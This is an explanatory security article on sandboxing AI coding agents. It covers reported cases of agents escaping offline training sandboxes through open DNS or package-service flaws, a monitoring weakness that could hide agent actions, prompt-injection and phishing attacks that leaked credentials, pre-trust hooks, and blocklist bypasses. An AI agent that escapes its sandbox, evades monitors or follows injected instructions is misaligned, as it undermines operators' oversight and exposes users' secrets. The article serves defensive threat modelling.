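Engineers can read these incidents as a list of familiar mistakes or as a sign that avoiding such mistakes is no longer enough. The table compares the three cases in which someone meant to keep an agent offline.

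| Case | Barrier | Time to detection | Would a check beforehand have found the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations | None, by mistake | About three months or more | Yes |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Connections blocked, but DNS left open | 15 minutes | Probably, if the check had covered DNS |
| OpenAI, 8 July | Connections blocked, but with access to a package service that had unknown flaws | 11.5 days | It would have found the route but not the flaws |

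Every row offers some support for Ptacek and Whiteley, who blamed OpenAI's test environment for the July escape. A careful engineer would not have given hundreds of agents the same login, or let them write to a service that could reach the internet. Even the kernel flaw that agents used on 19 July was already public. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise blames the way laboratories buy their evaluations, since one outside partner had built the environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents.

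The opposing case rests mainly on what happened after each repair. OpenAI is wealthy and has strong reasons to avoid another scandal, yet agents found a new flaw in its package service almost immediately after it rebuilt the service in July. It announced stronger controls in August, and an agent got round them 33 days later. An environment used by thousands of researchers changes constantly, so there will probably always be some mistake for a persistent agent to find. On this view, large organisations cannot keep a sandbox "properly configured" for long.

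OpenAI's account deserves some caution, because a company whose product has attacked another firm looks better if the attack required unprecedented skill than if it required a shared password. However, the developer of the package service confirmed that the flaws were real.

Three tests would help decide between these readings. The easiest would check Ptacek's claim about older models by rebuilding the July environment, cutting it off from the real internet, and putting a freely available model from 2025 in it. If that model gets out, the environment was weak, and we can learn little about newer models from the escape.

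In another test, outside engineers would list every escape route they had closed in a carefully configured sandbox, and the strongest available agents would then try to break out. If nearly all the escapes used a listed route that someone had reopened, better discipline would solve most of the problem. If the agents kept finding unknown flaws in correctly configured software, discipline would not be enough.

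The last test is whether each round of repairs makes escape harder. Agent-hours per escape would measure this better than elapsed time, because fewer running agents make fewer attempts. The September incident came 33 days after OpenAI's August announcement, compared with an interval of one or two days in July, but OpenAI had paused much of its training for part of the summer.

OpenAI has since run something close to the second test. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack its new offline environments. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, attributes these failures both to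 unknown flaws in open-source software and to its own misconfigured services. The result therefore partly supports each side. The unknown flaws matter more, because they turned up in an environment that OpenAI had just strengthened and was watching closely.

OpenAI fixed what the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so it was judging the sandbox by how difficult it would be to escape unnoticed.

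Much therefore depends on the monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

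## Which standard fits which coding assistant

The right sandbox for a coding assistant depends on the machine it runs on and the work it does. OpenAI has staff to answer its monitors' alerts at any hour. A developer usually has nobody watching, but seldom has anything that a state would spend millions to steal. Developers can choose a sandbox by writing a threat model, a short account of what an attacker might want and how they could get it.

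### Six questions for a threat model

1. **What could a thief take?** The list should include every file the assistant's commands can read, not just the project. NVIDIA notes that developers' machines often hold access tokens and login keys as well as source code. Alderson, in *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think*, adds the assistant's own logs, because a crash report or a pasted set-up command can leave a password in them.
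2. **Who wants it, and how much can they spend?** RAND's five classes of attacker give a rough budget. Someone who plants the same hidden instructions in many public repositories can spread that budget over all the developers who open one.
3. **What does the assistant read?** Outsiders may be able to write to web pages, pull requests, a project's history, the instruction files that assistants load, and the replies of remote tools.
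4. **Where can it write or send data?** The answer includes permitted addresses, files that other programs run, and internal services. Alderson often sees test databases on which the assistant's account has far too many rights. An account with full rights can make the database server run commands, which gives the assistant a second machine outside its container.
5. **Who would notice, and how soon?** Codex can export a log of the agent's actions, but the export is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If nobody reads the logs, the owner may learn of a theft from the next cloud bill.
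6. **What would a loss cost the owner?** A company that expects 100 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a $200,000 loss, has an expected loss of $20,000 a year. Spending much more than that on protection is hard to justify, unless a single loss could ruin the company.

The inequality that shows when an attack is worthwhile takes its figures from what a thief could steal and who wants it. What the assistant reads, writes and sends shows how the attack could succeed. The sandbox has to hold until someone notices the attack.

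### How much a user's approval adds

Asking the user before each risky command may not ensure that someone notices a harmful one, because users approve nearly all of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users had approved about 93% of them and were approving 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, so they do examine some requests more closely.

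Anthropic tested how often users miss dangerous commands. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the user reviews commands, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have cared less than developers working on their own projects would.

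The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's process sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%, so a developer who would have seen 100 now sees 16. That should reduce fatigue, but even early in a session the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

Using both reviewers would have helped very little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so together they would still have missed 10.4%, compared with 11% for auto mode alone.

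In Anthropic's earlier figures, auto mode missed about 17% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user asked for. If an agent attempted ten such actions and the misses were independent, there would be an 84% chance of at least one getting through.

A deliberate attacker can do better. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against auto mode, and all of them failed. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) reported an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". But later in August, Willison described an attack by Johann Rehberger that, by Rehberger's account, worked 80% of the time. It led the agent to run a malicious file that came with a download. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up. Much of the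 difference is probably because Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, whereas Rehberger designed his for auto mode.

### The phishing exercise

Anthropic's phishing exercise shows why reviewing the agent's intentions is not enough. Claude Code sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have done so too, and concludes that only limits on file access or outgoing traffic would have prevented this.

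When Claude Code's sandbox is on, its default rules still let commands read credential files. Outside auto mode, it asks the user about each new network address, but in this attack the attacker had already deceived the user. A strict allowlist, which refuses unknown addresses without asking, would have stopped the upload.

The attack prompt remained dangerous after the exercise. Researchers posted it in the company's chat system for discussion, and a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read that system. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

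### Settings that ran before the user agreed

Sometimes the attack comes before any approval. Three Claude Code flaws took effect before the user had agreed to trust a project's folder. In the simplest, a developer downloaded a repository to review a proposed change. The repository's settings file contained a hook, which is a command the assistant runs automatically. Claude Code read the settings as it started, so the attacker's command ran before the trust prompt appeared.

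*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* confirms two such flaws using the US government's vulnerability database. One let untrusted project code run, and the other could leak data, including the user's Anthropic keys. Anthropic has fixed both flaws and advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

A project's settings can no longer start Claude Code in auto mode or turn off all its permission checks. But according to Anthropic's sandbox guide, those settings can still list commands to run outside the sandbox unless an administrator requires sandboxing, so trusting a folder remains a security decision.

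### Default settings in three products

The table compares the assistants' default settings, based on documentation from October and November 2026 for Claude Code, June 2026 for Codex, and November 2026 for Cursor.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off | On | On for commands that can run inside it |
| Where sandboxed commands may write | The project and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders | The project and temporary folders |
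| Network access from the sandbox | No address without approval | Off | A built-in list of package and code-hosting sites |
| Who reviews exceptions | A classifier, then the user after repeated blocks | The user | A classifier, with the user as a fallback |

By default, Claude Code relies mainly on auto mode's classifier, a probabilistic defence. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety. Codex starts with a deterministic control, and Cursor combines both.

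Claude Code's and Cursor's sandboxes both let commands read files outside the project by default. On 1 October, Cursor added an option to restrict this, according to its *Run Modes*. Cursor's built-in list of permitted network addresses includes GitHub and Google's cloud services, where anyone can open an account, so an attacker might be able to receive stolen files through a permitted address, as happened with Claude Cowork.

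All three products can run commands outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside it, Claude Code and Cursor can retry it outside with their classifiers' approval. Codex needs approval from the user, or from a second model if the user chooses. OpenAI stresses that using the second model changes the reviewer, not the sandbox's limits, but a wrong decision by the user or the model can still let a harmful command run outside those limits. Claude Code's users can turn off these retries.

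Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands. The assistant's own file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it, so a developer who wants to restrict those too has to run the whole assistant in a container or virtual machine.

### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's security testers treat three controls as mandatory for coding assistants and recommend six more. The table gives the main reason for each.

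| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to approved addresses | Mandatory | Attackers cannot easily take data out or control the machine remotely |
| Block writing outside the project | Mandatory | Other programs automatically run some of the files there |
| Block writing to configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Hooks and tool settings often run outside the sandbox |
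| Block reading outside the project | Recommended | The agent cannot search the machine for secrets and weaknesses |
| Put the whole editor in the sandbox | Recommended | The same limits then apply to hooks and tools |
| Use a virtual machine | Recommended | A flaw in the sandbox's kernel does not expose the host's kernel |
| Ask again for every exception | Recommended | One approval should not cover later actions |
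| Supply secrets from outside the sandbox | Recommended | The agent never holds them |
| Clear or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Code and secrets do not pile up in it |

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits. An assistant can check a command before running it, but it cannot control the programs that command starts. Alderson gives the example of a developer who lets the assistant do little more than edit the project and run its tests. The assistant can still write a test that deletes the developer's files. Lists of forbidden commands can also be bypassed. *The Balkanization* describes a study of 1,709 such lists, in which between 69% and 98.6% were vulnerable, depending on the kind of bypass.

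For everyday use, NVIDIA suggests company-wide bans that no user can override, free access to most of the project, and a few named exceptions. The user decides about everything else. The testers caught few dangerous commands, so a company should keep those decisions rare and use the bans to protect its most valuable files.

Blocking reads outside the project is only a recommendation, perhaps because many development tools need files elsewhere. On a machine with valuable keys it should be mandatory, because an agent can't leak a key it hasn't read.

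### Three worked cases

The figures below are illustrative. They show how to apply the threat model and are not estimates for any real company.

| | Laptop holding cloud keys | Disposable runner testing a stranger's code | Research agent on a laboratory's shared cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's budget | $10,000, spread over 1,000 developers | $20,000 to find a way out of a microVM | $10 million |
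| Value to the attacker | $5,000 per key | $50 of computing time | $1 billion for model weights and research methods |
| Leak time | Under a second | No secrets to leak | 30 days for the weights, 27 seconds for a 10 MB code repository |
| Time to detect and stop | 24 hours | Nobody notices, but the job ends after 10 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Blast radius | The company's cloud account, a $200,000 loss | One job or, after an escape, one host until its nightly rebuild | The whole cluster and possibly other companies |

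**The laptop.** The criminal plants hidden instructions that reach 1,000 developers, at a cost of $10 each. The attack pays if its success rate is above

$10 / $5,000 = 0.2%

The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 stayed below the break-even rate when attackers had one attempt, but not when they had 100 and could adapt. Even after 720 failed attempts against auto mode, the true success rate could still be about 0.4%, twice the break-even rate.

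A stronger sandbox hardly changes this. If the criminal also needs a $2,000 kernel exploit that works on every laptop, the cost rises to $12 per developer and the break-even rate to 0.24%. Quicker detection doesn't help much either, because a 60-character key would leak in eight minutes even at 1 bit a second.

The developer therefore has to keep the key out of the assistant's reach. If the assistant instead gets a token that expires after an hour, opens only a test account and is worth $20 to the thief, the attack is profitable only if it succeeds against more than half of the developers. Claude Code can hide credential files from sandboxed commands or give those commands placeholders, but it has no built-in list of what to protect, so the user has to name each file.

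Once the key is removed, the cost standard is enough. A process sandbox with a short, fixed list of allowed addresses would be adequate for most work. A proved boundary would add little because this attacker uses channels that the developer permits.

An open-source project uses disposable runners to test changes that strangers propose. Each test runs in a new microVM with no secrets, a ten-minute limit, and no network access except to a read-only package store. The stranger's code runs immediately, so the attacker doesn't need to deceive a model.

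Spending $20,000 to escape a microVM and gain $50 of computing time makes no sense against a single host. But a reusable exploit would break even after 400 similar hosts, so the operator still needs to install updates promptly. The operator has good reason to choose a microVM over an ordinary container, where a $2,000 kernel exploit would break even after only 40 hosts and an exploit that is already public would cost almost nothing.

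If the same host also signs the project's releases, a criminal who could slip code into them might value the host at $1 million. The $20,000 attack would then pay if its chance of success were above 2%, so the project should sign its releases on another machine.

If an AI agent runs the tests, its own login also has to stay out of the microVM. OpenAI warns that when the agent has full access inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in it, including Codex's credentials. Willison helped release software that keeps the agent outside the sandbox and sends only its code in. Codex's cloud service removes the secrets configured for an environment before the agent starts work. But the set-up script runs earlier with those secrets, so removing them helps only if the maintainers wrote that script, not the stranger.

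The cost standard is enough for this runner. Anthropic suggests users can run its command sandbox inside a virtual machine as another layer, but keeping secrets and release signing off the host matters more. A person also has to review the proposed change, because a stranger who can edit the tests can make them pass.

A laboratory runs 1,000 research agents a day on a cluster that also holds model weights. An attack that costs $10 million and could bring in $1 billion is profitable on average if its chance of success is above 1%. An agent that escapes to finish its task doesn't weigh cost against profit.

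If the laboratory caps outgoing traffic at 3 million bits a second, about 1 GB could leave in the 45 minutes it needs to stop a leak. That is only 0.1% of the weights, but it is enough for 100 code repositories of 10 MB each. The 45-minute figure is optimistic, since OpenAI took more than two and a half hours in September.

Testing cannot show that such a cluster is safe enough. To keep the chance of any escape in a year below 1%, the laboratory would need the chance of escape in each run to be below about 1 in 36 million, assuming that runs are independent. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 109 million runs without an escape, which would cost $8.7 billion at $80 per run.

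The cost standard is therefore not enough for the boundary around the weights. The laboratory should keep its most valuable weights on machines where agents' code never runs, behind a simple hardware limit on outgoing data. It also needs to remove long-lived credentials, services that let agents leave each other messages, and any service that can reach the internet. Research methods are small enough to get out under the data limit, so each agent should see only the part of them that its task requires.

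A mathematical proof would be most valuable for the small components that keep agents apart from one another and from the model weights. Existing proofs cover only part of what these components do. AWS, for example, has not yet verified how its engine manages attached devices, which matters because AI research depends on attached AI chips. Until proofs cover such devices, keeping the weights physically separate is safer.

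### When developers turn the sandbox off

Developers may turn off a sandbox that gets in their way, and Zed, which makes a code editor, notes that "a disabled sandbox is not a very effective sandbox". Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because developers have to configure each new capability. Docker and most database clients do not work in Claude Code's sandbox. The usual remedy is to exclude the command from the sandbox, so that it runs with the user's full rights.

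Usage figures support the objection. In data Anthropic published in August, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. These figures concern approval requests, but developers tired of interruptions may well treat a sandbox the same way.

A less restrictive sandbox can protect a company better if fewer developers turn it off. Suppose a strict sandbox stops 99% of attacks when it is on, but 40% of developers turn it off, while a looser one stops 90% and only 5% turn it off. If attacks fall evenly on all developers, the strict sandbox stops about 59% of all attacks and the looser one about 86%.

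Defenders of sandboxes reply that a good one reduces interruptions. Claude Code's 84% drop in approval requests supports this, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* makes the same argument for Codex. Narrow exceptions also help. In auto mode, Claude Code can allow access to a network address only while a single command runs.

If a tool cannot work inside the sandbox, the developer can move the boundary outwards. Alderson recommends temporary virtual machines, in which an agent can use Docker freely. He finds they start in seconds from a saved copy.

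Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file limits and network limits because each depends on the other. An agent without network limits could send out the user's login keys, and one without file limits could alter the system to gain network access.

An administrator can also require Claude Code's sandbox, prevent the program from starting without it, and forbid retries outside it. This works best on a research cluster, where the laboratory controls every machine and one unconfined agent could expose everyone's work. On laptops, developers can usually find another way to run a tool that the sandbox blocks. This is another reason to keep valuable keys off laptops, so that a developer who turns off the sandbox has much less to lose.
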